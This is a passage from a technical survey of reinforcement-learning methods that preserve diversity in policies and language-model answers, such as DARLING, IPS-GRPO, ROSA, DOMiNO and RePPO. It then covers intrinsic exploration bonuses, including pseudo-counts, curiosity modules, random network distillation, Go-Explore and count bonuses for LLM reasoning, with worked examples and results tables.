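where $\tau_i$ is one complete attempt and $R(\tau_i)$ its return. Every attempt in the group receives the same credit, including those that failed. The purpose is to keep unusual attempts alive until the policy has learned to make them work.

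They tested this in small grid worlds with locked doors, where an agent follows instructions such as fetching a particular object. Two attempts counted as different if the agent visited different sets of rooms. On the Pickup tasks, the agent succeeded 63% of the time. The success rate was 33% with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits the size of each update, and 40% with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. On another set of tasks, the advantage over REINFORCE was less than two percentage points.

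The differences were larger when the agent started in an unfamiliar place. In a four-room world, the policy from which both agents began succeeded 65% of the time from such starts. Training for variety raised this to 89%, while training with PPO lowered it to 15%. The method needs several attempts from the same situation, so the experimenters had to be able to return the environment to an earlier state, which is possible in a simulator but usually not with a physical robot.

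### When a worse policy scores higher

Multiplying reward by variety can give a poor policy a higher score than a good one. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, show this with three possible answers, of which A and B are right and C is wrong. A policy that gives A 99% of the time and C otherwise has an average reward of 0.99. A policy that gives A and C equally often has an average reward of only 0.5, but it scores higher because its answers are more varied.

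Under DARLING's formula, a correct answer A earns a reward only to the extent that the other samples differ from it. If A is the only right answer and the policy gives A with probability $p$ and a wrong answer C otherwise, its average score is $p(1-p)$. This score is 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$ and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at $p = 0.5$, so the highest-scoring policy is wrong half the time. The formula of Hamid and colleagues gives the same scores when there are two samples per group.

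Whether training leads to that policy depends on how the algorithm assigns credit. DARLING treats the variety factor as a fixed part of each answer's reward. A wrong answer earns zero however unusual it is, so in any group with both right and wrong answers, the right ones are above average. The updates therefore keep making the right answer more likely, even past the halfway point, where the average score peaks. GX-Chen and colleagues describe this mismatch as a bias in the gradient, but here the bias helps.

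DARLING loses some average reward when an inferior answer earns partial reward. With rewards of 1 and 0.5 and large groups, its updates balance when the better answer has a probability of two-thirds, which gives an average reward of 0.83. The objection applies more fully to the group score, because its shared credit follows the gradient of that score. In a task of naming triangles in a memorised graph, Hamid and colleagues found that their method produced slightly fewer valid triangles than PPO, but a larger number of distinct ones.

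If the diversity bonus is added to the reward instead of multiplied by it, the best policy depends on the bonus's weight. Suppose there is one right and one wrong answer, and the policy gives the right one with probability $p$. If the objective is the average reward plus $c$ times the chance that two samples differ, it equals $p + 2cp(1-p)$. Always being right is best as long as $c$ is at most 0.5, but at $c = 1$ the best policy is right only 75% of the time. An additive objective can still give good results when the two terms are on comparable scales. In DARLING's experiments, an additive version produced 5.2 distinct answers and the multiplicative one 5.5.

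### Dividing reward by frequency

Sinha and colleagues remove the advantage of common answers with inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. The average of $r_i/p_i$ is just the sum of all the rewards, whatever the policy does, so its true gradient is zero. The method works because the algorithm treats the divisor as a constant when it computes the update. The logits then change at the rate

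$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = r_i - p_i \sum_k r_k,$$

which is zero when $p_i = r_i / \sum_k r_k$. Each outcome's probability is then proportional to its reward.

When probabilities are proportional to rewards, outcomes with rewards of 1, 1 and 0.5 have probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Both of the best outcomes remain likely, but the inferior one lowers the average reward from 1 to 0.9. The loss can be much larger when there are many mediocre outcomes. If one outcome has a reward of 1 and a hundred others have rewards of 0.1 each, the best outcome has a probability of only 1/11. The probabilities also depend on where zero lies on the reward scale. Adding 1 to every reward in the first example doesn't change how policies rank by average reward, but it raises the inferior outcome's probability from 20% to 27%.

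IPS-GRPO, the practical version, adds three steps to GRPO. The algorithm

1. samples a group of answers and identifies the outcome of each;
2. counts how often each outcome occurs in the group;
3. divides each reward by that frequency, or by a small minimum value if the frequency is lower, and then makes the usual GRPO update.

Suppose a group of eight contains outcome A five times, B twice and C once, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0.5 respectively. The scaled reward is 1.6 for each A and 4 for each B or C. The totals for A, B and C are then 8, 8 and 4, the same proportions as the target. The scaling has no effect on an outcome that is missing from the group.

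The first test was a grid with several equally rewarding regions, where the aim was to end in each cell with a frequency proportional to its reward. IPS-GRPO's error was about a tenth of GRPO's in two dimensions, but only 29% lower in four. The second test was HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with many valid answers, all of them known. The table shows the share of valid answers that each trained model found.

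| HypoSpace task | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules that fit observed traits | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The gains are large, but the causal result depended on the settings. The 43.9% came from the best of 15 combinations of group size and minimum frequency, and the others ranged from 17.6% to 42.2%. In a molecule-design task with a budget of 10,000 evaluations, the method found 1,580 distinct molecules above a demanding reward threshold, compared with 418 for REINVENT, an established method. On a harder version with half the budget and a lower threshold, the method found 1,478 and REINVENT found 1.

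IPS-GRPO preserves variety only between outcomes that the designer has labelled. Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two equally rewarding destinations, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by 7. A policy trained with GRPO ended up going almost always to the first. With IPS-GRPO, the policy kept visiting both but settled on a few routes to each.

In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) also train towards a target distribution, but they calculate it separately for each group of samples. Their method, DMPO, gives sample $i$ a target share proportional to $\exp(r_i/T)$, where $r_i$ is the sample's reward and $T$ controls how strongly the target favours high rewards. DMPO then adds a penalty to the GRPO objective for the squared difference between the target shares and the policy's own shares. They argue that GRPO collapses because it minimises a *reverse* KL divergence,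 which averages over the policy's own samples and so penalises the policy only slightly for ignoring a good answer. The *forward* KL divergence averages over the target and penalises such omissions heavily. But both divergences are zero when the policy matches the target, so the choice between them matters only if the policy cannot represent the target or training does not reach it.

DMPO computes the policy's shares from the average log-probability per token (a word or part of one), which can greatly exaggerate the target's preference for better answers. If two 100-token answers have rewards that differ by 0.1, and $T = 1$, the target makes the better one 1.1 times as likely. Matching that ratio per token makes the whole answer about 22,000 times as likely, so the policy would almost never give the other. DMPO raised the quality of solutions to hard optimisation problems from 40.1% to 43.9%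 of a reference value, and mathematics scores by 2 percentage points, but these gains in quality are only indirect evidence of variety.

### Rewarding a set of answers for covering several goals

GX-Chen and colleagues start from uncertainty about what the user wants. Someone who asks for a proof might want a short one or a detailed one, and a policy that always gives the same kind will disappoint some users. Their framework, Randomized Objectives, Set Actions (ROSA), replaces the single reward function with a probability distribution $\rho$ over possible reward functions. The policy draws $n$ answers, and each possible reward function scores only the best of them:

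$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{Y_1,\dots,Y_n \sim \pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \rho}\Big[\max_{1 \le i \le n} R(Y_i)\Big].$$

Suppose there are two equally likely goals, one satisfied only by answer A and the other only by B, and the policy draws two answers independently. If each draw satisfies a goal with probability $p$, at least one of the two does so with probability $1-(1-p)^2$. A policy that always gives A scores 1 on the first goal and 0 on the second, an average of 0.5. A policy that gives A or B with equal probability scores 0.75 on each.

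Their theorem generalises this to $m$ equally likely goals, each with one right answer. For any $n$ of at least 2, the only optimal policy gives each right answer probability $1/m$. Slightly increasing an answer's probability $p_i$ raises the score in proportion to $(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, which is larger for less likely answers, so shifting probability towards them improves the score until all are equal. The result requires both several reward functions and several answers per draw. With only one reward function, a deterministic policy remains optimal even when the best of several answers is taken, and with only one answer per draw, the reward functions reduce to their average.

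If the goals are not equally likely, how often the optimal policy gives each answer also depends on $n$. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and two samples, it gives the two answers 70% and 30% of the time. With eight samples, the split is about 53% to 47%, because a large group will usually contain the less likely answer, so the policy can cover both goals well.

The next table compares ROSA with the reward-times-variety score from DARLING, using two samples and the same three answers as before.

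| Policy | Average reward | Reward × variety | ROSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 99% A, 1% C (wrong) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 50% A, 50% C (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 45% A, 45% B, 10% C (wrong) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 50% A, 50% B | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

ROSA gives no credit for wrong answers, so the half-wrong policy no longer scores higher than the nearly perfect one. The policy in the fourth row is wrong 10% of the time and still scores higher than one that always gives A, which contradicts the claim by GX-Chen and colleagues that ROSA ranks imperfect policies correctly by reward. ROSA does have a weaker but still useful property: moving probability from C to a right answer always raises the score.

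In training, each answer's credit for a goal is the group's best score on that goal minus the best score without that answer. If two answers satisfy the same goal equally well, neither earns credit for it, because removing either one would leave the best score unchanged. This discourages repetition without measuring the distance between answers.

The language-model experiments used a two-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems with four reward functions, each requiring a correct answer within a certain range of lengths. Ordinary training produced answers mostly between 400 and 1,600 characters long. ROSA produced answers in all four ranges and solved as many problems as ordinary training. The extra length can be padding. In one published example, the model solved a one-line calculation in 196 characters, and then in 4,245 characters by repeating the working and adding general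 remarks about complex numbers.

Another experiment used eight judges, of whom six, three or one had the correct answer to each problem. The model had no information about which judges were correct. ROSA handled the errors better than ordinary training or two methods that penalise disagreement between judges, and its pass@k was higher on a competition not used in training. But the policy can only be as well calibrated as the distribution of rewards. If eight equally trusted judges each favour a different answer, the theorem's optimal policy gives each answer one-eighth of the time, so at least seven-eighths of its answers are wrong.

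### Variety within a tolerance

A designer can also decide in advance how much performance to give up. Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, train a set of policies to be as different as possible while each stays close to the best achievable return:

$$\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n} \text{Diversity}(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v(\pi_i) \ge \alpha v^* \text{ for every } i.$$

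Here $v(\pi_i)$ is a policy's return, $v^*$ is the optimal return and $\alpha$ is the tolerance. If the optimal return is 1,000 and $\alpha = 0.9$, any policy with a return of at least 900 is acceptable.

DOMiNO describes each policy by the average values of chosen features, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, and rewards it for making these averages differ from those of the most similar policy in the set. Suppose the only feature is whether the robot's left foot is on the ground, and one policy has it down 80% of the time while the most similar policy has it down 60%. The first policy then earns a bonus of 0.2 at each step when the foot is down, which encourages it to keep the foot down even more often. A second version of the bonus shrinks as the policies separate and, beyond a chosen distance, rewards them for becoming more similar.

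An adjustable weight enforces the tolerance. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) explains that the first policy pursues only the task reward and provides the estimate of $v^*$. For each other policy, the weight shifts towards the task when the policy is below the threshold and towards diversity when it is above. A simulated two-legged walker whose task reward was only for standing learned to stand on both legs, to balance on either one with the other raised forwards or backwards, to spread its legs and to stamp. The experiments did not compare DOMiNO with rival methods, and the convergence theory behind it does not cover maximising distance, which is not a convex cost.

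*Mode-conditioned* training applies a similar threshold to individual answers from a language model. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) gives a single model an instruction such as "You are role 3", a simple form of the labels used in skill learning. The model answers each prompt in six roles. An answer earns a bonus for its distance from the closest of the other five, but only if its quality passes a threshold based on five answers from the original model to the same prompt. The training also penalises excessive length, switching languages and mentioning the role.

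Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original model. Its average score on seven general tests also rose by 10.3 percentage points. Without the role instruction, the model gives a single ordinary answer, which is useful for questions such as Einstein's date of birth.

### Populations that push one another apart

Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, use no threshold. They start from an objective that adds up the quality $f_i$ of every policy and subtracts a penalty for each similar pair:

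$$S = \sum_i f_i - \sum_{i<j} \sqrt{f_i f_j}\, \exp\!\big(-\|b_i - b_j\|^2/\ell^2\big).$$

The behaviour descriptor $b_i$ is a short list of numbers, such as how often each foot touches the ground, and $\ell$ sets how far apart two behaviours must be to count as different. Two policies of quality 1 together score $2 - 1 = 1$ if they are identical, so the duplicate adds nothing. They score 1.63 if their descriptors are $\ell$ apart, and almost 2 if they are far apart.

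The gradient of this objective rewards each policy for doing the task and for moving away from good policies that behave similarly. But if a policy has many close neighbours, the weight on its task reward can become negative. With three identical neighbours of equal quality, the weight is $1 - 3/2 = -0.5$, and the policy would learn to do the task badly. Such reversals made training unstable, so the practical algorithm, RePPO, keeps the task weight at 1 and does not follow the exact gradient.

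RePPO had the best combined score for quality and variety on four simulated walking tasks, although one archive-based method matched it on one of them. The population's average return fell because some of the less common gaits were slower, but its best policies had returns close to those from independent training. In the Atari game Seaquest, every independently trained policy patrolled near the sea floor. Pushing the policies apart led RePPO to a better strategy in four of five runs, where its best policy operated just below the surface and outscored all the independently trained ones.

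Hedayatian and colleagues also trained groups of five language models on mathematics problems, with descriptors for the use of code, checking, symbols and formatting. The effective number of distinct styles rose from about 1.0 to 1.9 for one base model and to 2.6 for another, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Each group solved as many problems as five independently trained models. The models differed mostly in how they presented their solutions, because the descriptors measured presentation.

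### A varied team of chess players

In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) asked whether variety could help AlphaZero, which already plays chess better than any human. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and it chooses moves by searching ahead with a neural network. It still fails on some puzzles that people can solve, often because the positions are unlike those in its own games. The researchers trained a team of players within one network, each with its own label. One player was rewarded only for winning, while the others also earned a DOMiNO-style bonus for placing their pieces differently from their most similar teammate. The players learned to favour different openings, pawn structures and sides for castling.

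On five sets of hard puzzles, the team solved more than AlphaZero did. The gains were largest when a puzzle counted as solved if any player found the answer, a rule that gives the team several attempts, as pass@k does. Extra attempts explain only part of the improvement, because the player that pursued only wins also outperformed AlphaZero, and more varied teams solved more puzzles than more uniform ones. Training AlphaZero several times from different random starting points also helped, so some useful variety arises without a bonus for it.

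In full games the team had to choose a player without knowing the answer. Its best single player was 30 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero. The players specialised in different openings, and choosing among them raised the advantage to 50 points. This is a modest but useful advantage, corresponding to an expected score of about 57%.

### The information each method needs

| Method | What the designer must supply | Main cost or risk |
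|---|---|---|
| Diversity bonus | A distance or a test of sameness | Wrong answers can count as variety, and the policy can exploit a poor distance |
| IPS-GRPO | An outcome label for each answer | Inferior answers keep a share |
| ROSA | A distribution over reward functions | The policy covers mistaken goals too |
| DOMiNO | Behaviour features and a tolerance | Policies may lose return up to the tolerance |
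| RePPO | A behaviour descriptor and a distance scale | The average policy gets somewhat worse |

Outcomes are easy to label when answers are numbers or molecules, but not when they are essays. Two essays are almost never identical, so IPS-GRPO would treat each as a separate outcome with the same frequency and scale every reward equally. A classifier like DARLING's could group essays by meaning, but the method would then depend on a test of whether two essays mean the same thing. ROSA doesn't need a distance measure between answers, but to preserve every right answer it needs a separate reward function for each, so someone must be able to tell those answers apart.

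A tolerance is the easiest of these to explain to a user, but it depends on knowing the best achievable return. DOMiNO estimates that return from a policy trained only on the task reward. In a game like Seaquest, where ordinary training repeatedly misses the best strategy, the estimate would be too low, and DOMiNO would accept policies well short of the true optimum as nearly optimal.

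## Intrinsic rewards for exploration

An objective that rewards variety can only reinforce behaviour the policy already produces occasionally. In some environments, an agent that acts at random almost never reaches a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. The standard example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player crosses chambers full of traps to collect keys and jewels. Random actions earn a reward there about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). The expected number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of correct actions needed in a row. If an agent must choose correctly between two actions 20 times in a row, guessing succeeds about once in a million attempts.

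Researchers therefore add an intrinsic reward, which the algorithm generates whenever the agent meets something unfamiliar. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, write the total reward at each step as

$$r_t = e_t + \beta\, i_t,$$

where $e_t$ is the task reward and $i_t$ the intrinsic reward, often called an exploration bonus. The weight $\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL coefficient of the same name.

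### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends on $N$, the number of times the agent has visited a state. It is usually $1/\sqrt{N}$, because the error in an average of $N$ samples shrinks at that rate. The bonus is therefore large where the agent's estimates could still be badly wrong.

| Visit number $N$ | Bonus $1/\sqrt{N}$ | Bonus with $\beta = 0.05$ | Sum of $1/\sqrt{N}$ so far |
|---|---|---|---|
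| 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 2.8 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 18.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 198.5 |

Before weighting by $\beta$, an agent that visits one state 100 times collects 18.6 in bonuses, and an agent that visits 100 states once each collects 100.

Exact counting fails in a video game because the same screen rarely appears twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*. They used a density model, a program that gives each screen a probability based on the screens so far. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a screen before the model learns from it and $\rho'$ the probability afterwards. A model that simply counted would have $\rho = N/n$ and $\rho' = (N+1)/(n+1)$ after $n$ screens. Solving these two equations for $N$ gives

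$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}.$$

If seeing a screen once raises the probability the model assigns to it from 0.03 to 0.04, the pseudo-count is 2.9, so the screen counts as having appeared about three times. If the probability jumps from 0.0001 to 0.01, the pseudo-count is only 0.01 and the bonus is large. Seeing one screen also raises the probability of similar screens, so the agent gets only a small bonus for a familiar room where one enemy has moved.

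Most earlier agents scored close to zero on Montezuma's Revenge. With $\beta = 0.05$, Bellemare and colleagues' agent learned within 50 million frames to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run later consistently scored 6,600 points.

### What the weight does

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two rooms, one with a reward of 1 per visit and the other 0.5. The agent knows both rewards. It adds a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{N}$ to each, where $N$ is the number of visits to that room, including the coming one, and chooses the room with the larger total. The table shows the result of 10,000 choices.

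| $\beta$ | Visits to the poorer room | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure exploitation) | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 276 | 0.99 |
| 100 | about 3,350 | 0.83 |
| Bonus only (pure exploration) | 5,000 | 0.75 |

The poorer room attracts the agent only if its bonus exceeds 0.5, which it no longer does after $4\beta^2$ visits. At $\beta = 10$, the agent therefore visits that room fewer than 400 times, however long it runs. With no task reward, it keeps alternating between the rooms forever.

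Only the size of $\beta$ relative to the task reward matters. If every task reward in the example were ten times as large, $\beta = 10$ would have the effect that $\beta = 1$ has now. A weight that suits one game can therefore make the intrinsic reward outweigh the score in another, or have no effect.

### Prediction error as curiosity

Another kind of bonus pays the agent for situations it predicts badly. If the agent tried to predict every pixel, leaves moving in a breeze would earn it a reward indefinitely. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, avoid this by making predictions about learned features. Their curiosity module works as follows:

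1. An encoder network turns each observation $s_t$ into a list of numbers, $\phi(s_t)$.
2. An inverse model takes the features of two successive observations and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training on this task gives the encoder no reason to record things that the agent's actions do not affect.
3. A forward model takes the current features and the action and predicts the next features, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$.
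4. The intrinsic reward is the forward model's squared error, $i_t = \tfrac{\eta}{2}\,\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\|^2$, where $\eta$ is a scale factor.

They tested the module in a nine-room map of the game Doom, where the only reward was for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps away, it learned the task in every run with the module and in none without curiosity. From 350 steps away, the agent with the module succeeded in two of three runs, while a version that predicted pixels always failed. At the shorter distance, replacing 40% of the image with white noise badly affected the pixel version but did not harm the module's performance. The differences are large, though three runs per method is a small sample.

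### Training on curiosity alone

Pathak and colleagues also removed the task reward. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained only on curiosity crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, although it received no direct reward for either. Their explanation is that dying cuts the agent off from new parts of the level. The agent got stuck at a pit 38% of the way through, because crossing it takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses and the agent never saw anything on the other side that could have motivated it to cross.

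In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) repeated this in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They also removed the signal that a game had ended, because in some games an agent can score well just by learning to stay alive. The curious agent collected more game points than a random one in 75% of the Atari games when it used features from an inverse model, and in 70% when it used features from a network that kept its random starting values.

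In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, long rallies leave complicated patterns of bricks that are hard to predict, while losing restores the familiar full wall. The curious agent therefore kept the rally going and scored points as a by-product. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, it did worse than random play.

Random play is a low baseline, and Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity and score may align because of how the games are designed. Designers arrange a game so that a player who keeps finding new things also makes progress. Warehouses and chemical plants aren't designed this way, so we can infer little from these results about how useful pure curiosity would be there.

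### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, make the prediction problem itself arbitrary. A target network $f$ with random parameters, which never change, converts each observation into a list of numbers. A predictor network $\hat f$ learns to reproduce those numbers from the observations the agent has collected. The bonus is the remaining error,

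$$i_t = \|\hat f(s_t) - f(s_t)\|^2.$$

The target's output has no meaning, but predicting it is useful because a network's error is usually low on inputs like those in its training data and high on others. To test this, a predictor was trained on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with varying numbers of one other digit. The more examples of the other digit the training data included, the lower the error on new images of that digit.

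The table gives final average scores for random network distillation (RND), PPO trained on the task reward alone, and PPO with a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation's features.

| Game | Task reward only | With RND | With next-observation bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 33 | 69,571 |
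| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall | 0 | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |

With the RND bonus and no task reward, four of five runs on Montezuma's Revenge reached a best return of 6,700, and one run found 21 rooms. Exploration alone reached higher scores than exploitation alone, but the agent did not sustain them, because the bonus no longer rewarded picking up objects once this had become familiar.

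RND did not produce long-range planning. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and the last room is behind two of those doors. To save two keys for them, the agent has to leave easier doors shut and forgo the immediate reward for opening them. The bonus for saving keys was too small, and the agent saved them only rarely and by accident. Once it had collected the rewards it could get reliably, it also tended to jump back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues think this may be because dangerous situations are hard to reach and therefore stay rare in the agent's experience.

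### The noisy television

The next-observation bonus did worse on Montezuma's Revenge than no bonus at all, because rewarding prediction error has a well-known flaw. An agent watching random static on a television will never learn to predict the next picture, so its error never falls and it keeps getting rewarded for watching.

Suppose an agent's reward equals its squared prediction error. When it watches a fair coin flip, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, its best prediction is 0.5 and the error is always 0.25. Suppose also that a new corridor gives an error of 1 on the first visit, and that this error halves with each later visit. By the fourth visit the corridor's error is 0.125, and from then on the agent gets more reward from the coin than from the corridor.

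Burda and colleagues found such a source of randomness in Montezuma's Revenge. Their version of the game sometimes repeated the player's previous action, a common way to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. Near the boundary between two rooms, the agent therefore could not predict whether its next step would take it across. The agent with the next-observation bonus ended up going back and forth between them.

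*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) tested agents in a small grid world where one action turned about half of the next observation into random numbers. This action made an agent with a prediction-error bonus visit far fewer states, but barely affected an agent that estimated the unavoidable noise and discounted it. The inverse model of Pathak and colleagues protects only against noise that the agent can't influence. The curiosity study by Burda and colleagues showed in a 3D maze that this approach fails when the agent can influence the noise, for example by changing the channel on a TV.

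RND removes one source of the problem because its target network always gives the same output for the same observation. Randomness can still harm RND by producing a stream of new observations. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a bonus based on visit counts estimated from random coin flips. This bonus did about as well as RND on the standard version of Montezuma's Revenge, and better than RND when the experimenters made the game repeat actions more often.

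### Paying for learning progress

A more direct answer to the noisy television is to reward the fall in prediction error. If $e_n$ is the error on some event before the agent learns from a new observation and $e_{n+1}$ is the error afterwards, the *learning progress* is

$$e_n - e_{n+1}.$$

The agent's reward is the drop in its prediction error. Its error on the coin stays at 0.25, so it gets no reward for watching the coin. Its error on the corridor falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and then 0.125, which gives rewards of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The agent therefore prefers the corridor until it has learned to predict it, after which neither gives any reward.

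Learning progress is much harder to measure than error because the algorithm has to compare two noisy estimates whose difference may be tiny. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes a reward based on learning progress that works on Montezuma's Revenge. The reward declined gradually as the agent exhausted the area it knew, then rose sharply at around 20 million steps, when the agent entered a new region. Some task generators also use learning progress to choose what an agent should practise next.

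### How much the bonuses contribute

New bonuses tended to be introduced alongside a better learning algorithm or a longer training run, which made it hard to tell what had raised the scores. Taïga and colleagues tested several bonuses with the same agent, a strong Atari learner called Rainbow, training each for 200 million frames. On Montezuma's Revenge, epsilon-greedy did poorly, and the 2016 pseudo-count matched the newer bonuses at about 5,000 points. On five of the six hard-exploration games they examined, the bonuses did about as well as epsilon-greedy. On easier games, pseudo-counts lowered the score on all but Seaquest, while RND and the curiosity module only equalled epsilon-greedy.

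The comparison was somewhat unfavourable to RND, which was originally trained on nearly two billion frames with further techniques that Taïga and colleagues left out. They also tuned every bonus on Montezuma's Revenge alone. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that better learning algorithms produced much of the progress credited to exploration bonuses. It also shows that a poorly chosen $\beta$ can hurt performance in games where the task reward alone is enough to learn from.

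A bonus also runs out, and the agent's policy can then deteriorate. Pathak and colleagues took an agent that had learned Mario's first level by curiosity and placed it in the third, where it covered an average distance of 319 without further training. After they trained it there on curiosity alone, the average fell to 97.5. The agent could not get past a difficult point, and everything before that point had become predictable, so it received almost no reward and its policy slowly degenerated.

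### Remembering, returning and then exploring

In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) identify two further failures. The first is *detachment*, in which an agent loses track of a promising area. For example, an agent might start between two long corridors, explore half of the left one and then happen to turn right. By the time it has explored all of the right corridor, the unexplored half of the left one still offers a full bonus, but the familiar half leading there offers almost none. The policy may also have changed so much that the agent no longer goes that way.

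The other failure is *derailment*, in which the agent's exploratory actions stop it from returning to a promising place. If a route takes 100 exact actions and exploration gives each one a 5% chance of being wrong, the agent completes the route in 0.6% of attempts.

Their method, Go-Explore, separates returning from exploring. It keeps an archive of the places it has reached and repeats four steps:

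1. Choose a stored place, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Return to it without exploring, in the basic version by restoring a saved state of the game.
3. Explore from there, for example with 100 random actions.
4. Shrink each screen to a coarse grey image, so that similar screens fall into one *cell*. Store every new cell with the route to it, and replace an old route if the new one scores higher or is shorter.

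*Go-Explore* (2019), the first paper on the method, compares this to lighting a house one room at a time, always from a room that is already lit. The stored routes are fixed lists of actions, which fail if the game behaves slightly differently. A further stage therefore trains a policy to cope with random variation, using the routes as demonstrations. The table compares average scores on two games and includes earlier results only if they came from versions with randomly repeated actions.

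| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Best earlier algorithm | 11,618 | 0 |
| Go-Explore with shrunken screens | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore with hand-chosen features | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore with hand-chosen features and no restoring | 97,728 | 20,093 |

The hand-chosen features were the room, the player's position and, in Montezuma's Revenge, the level and keys held. They raised the score above the human record of 1.2 million, but they also gave Go-Explore information that earlier methods lacked. The version in the last row learns a policy for returning to a stored cell. It still beat earlier algorithms by a wide margin, so restoring saved games cannot explain the whole improvement.

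An experiment with a simulated robot arm gives a fairer comparison. The arm had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors, and received a reward only for putting it on the right shelf. Go-Explore found successful routes to all four. An agent with a count-based bonus for the same cells found none, even with 50 times as much training, and reached only a fraction of the cells. It never learned to grasp the object reliably, which Ecoffet and colleagues attribute to derailment.

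After these results, Atari was largely no longer useful for testing whether an algorithm could explore at all. At about the same time, DeepMind's Agent57 outperformed humans on the full set of Atari games, though under mostly deterministic conditions. The coin-flip and learning-progress papers later used Montezuma's Revenge to study randomness and how a bonus changes over time instead.

### Bonuses for language models

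A language model can write so many different texts that counting them is useless, but a mathematics question usually attracts only a few different final answers. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found fewer than 50 per question on average, even with many samples. They therefore count answers and ignore the reasoning. If the model has given answer $a$ to question $x$ a total of $N(x,a)$ times during training, the bonus is

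$$b(x,a) = \min\Big\{1, \sqrt{1/N(x,a)}\Big\}.$$

One argument for an exploration bonus is that GRPO made a model's answers less varied even on questions where every answer was wrong. Those questions gave the model no reward to learn from, but the loss of variety on solved questions carried over to them. By the end of training, the model had solved fewer of its training questions than the untrained model did with the same number of samples.

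The plain bonus increased the number of training questions solved but didn't consistently improve test results. Song and colleagues suspect that it leads the model to revisit wrong answers. Revisiting is useful with a slot machine, where a second pull gives new information about a lever, but one check settles whether an answer is correct. Their revised version, UCB-Con, subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus on its first three appearances and a penalty from the fifth onwards. A separate method, Batch, penalises answers that recur within the current group of eight, regardless of how often they appeared before.

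The table gives results at the end of training for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on easier questions and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on harder ones. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| Method | Llama pass@1 | Llama pass@32 | Qwen pass@1 | Qwen pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.5% | 39.5% | 39.9% | 58.0% |
| Plain count bonus | 23.3% | 42.5% | 39.2% | 58.0% |
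| UCB-Con | 22.8% | 41.7% | 41.9% | 58.9% |
| Batch | 23.8% | 42.6% | 41.2% | 59.4% |

The gains are modest, and the bonuses slow the loss of variety without stopping it. The Llama model's pass@32 peaked at 46.5% under GRPO and 46.7% under Batch, but finished several points lower under both. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the average policy gradient, so the advantage of UCB-Con over the plain bonus may come from how the constant affects small samples, or from an added rule that cancels the bonus when every answer in a group is correct.

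Song and colleagues also trained the Llama model on 996 questions that the untrained model had failed in all 512 attempts. The exploration bonus increased the number of questions solved by more than it had on easier ones, but training on this set did not meaningfully improve results on the separate test questions with any method.

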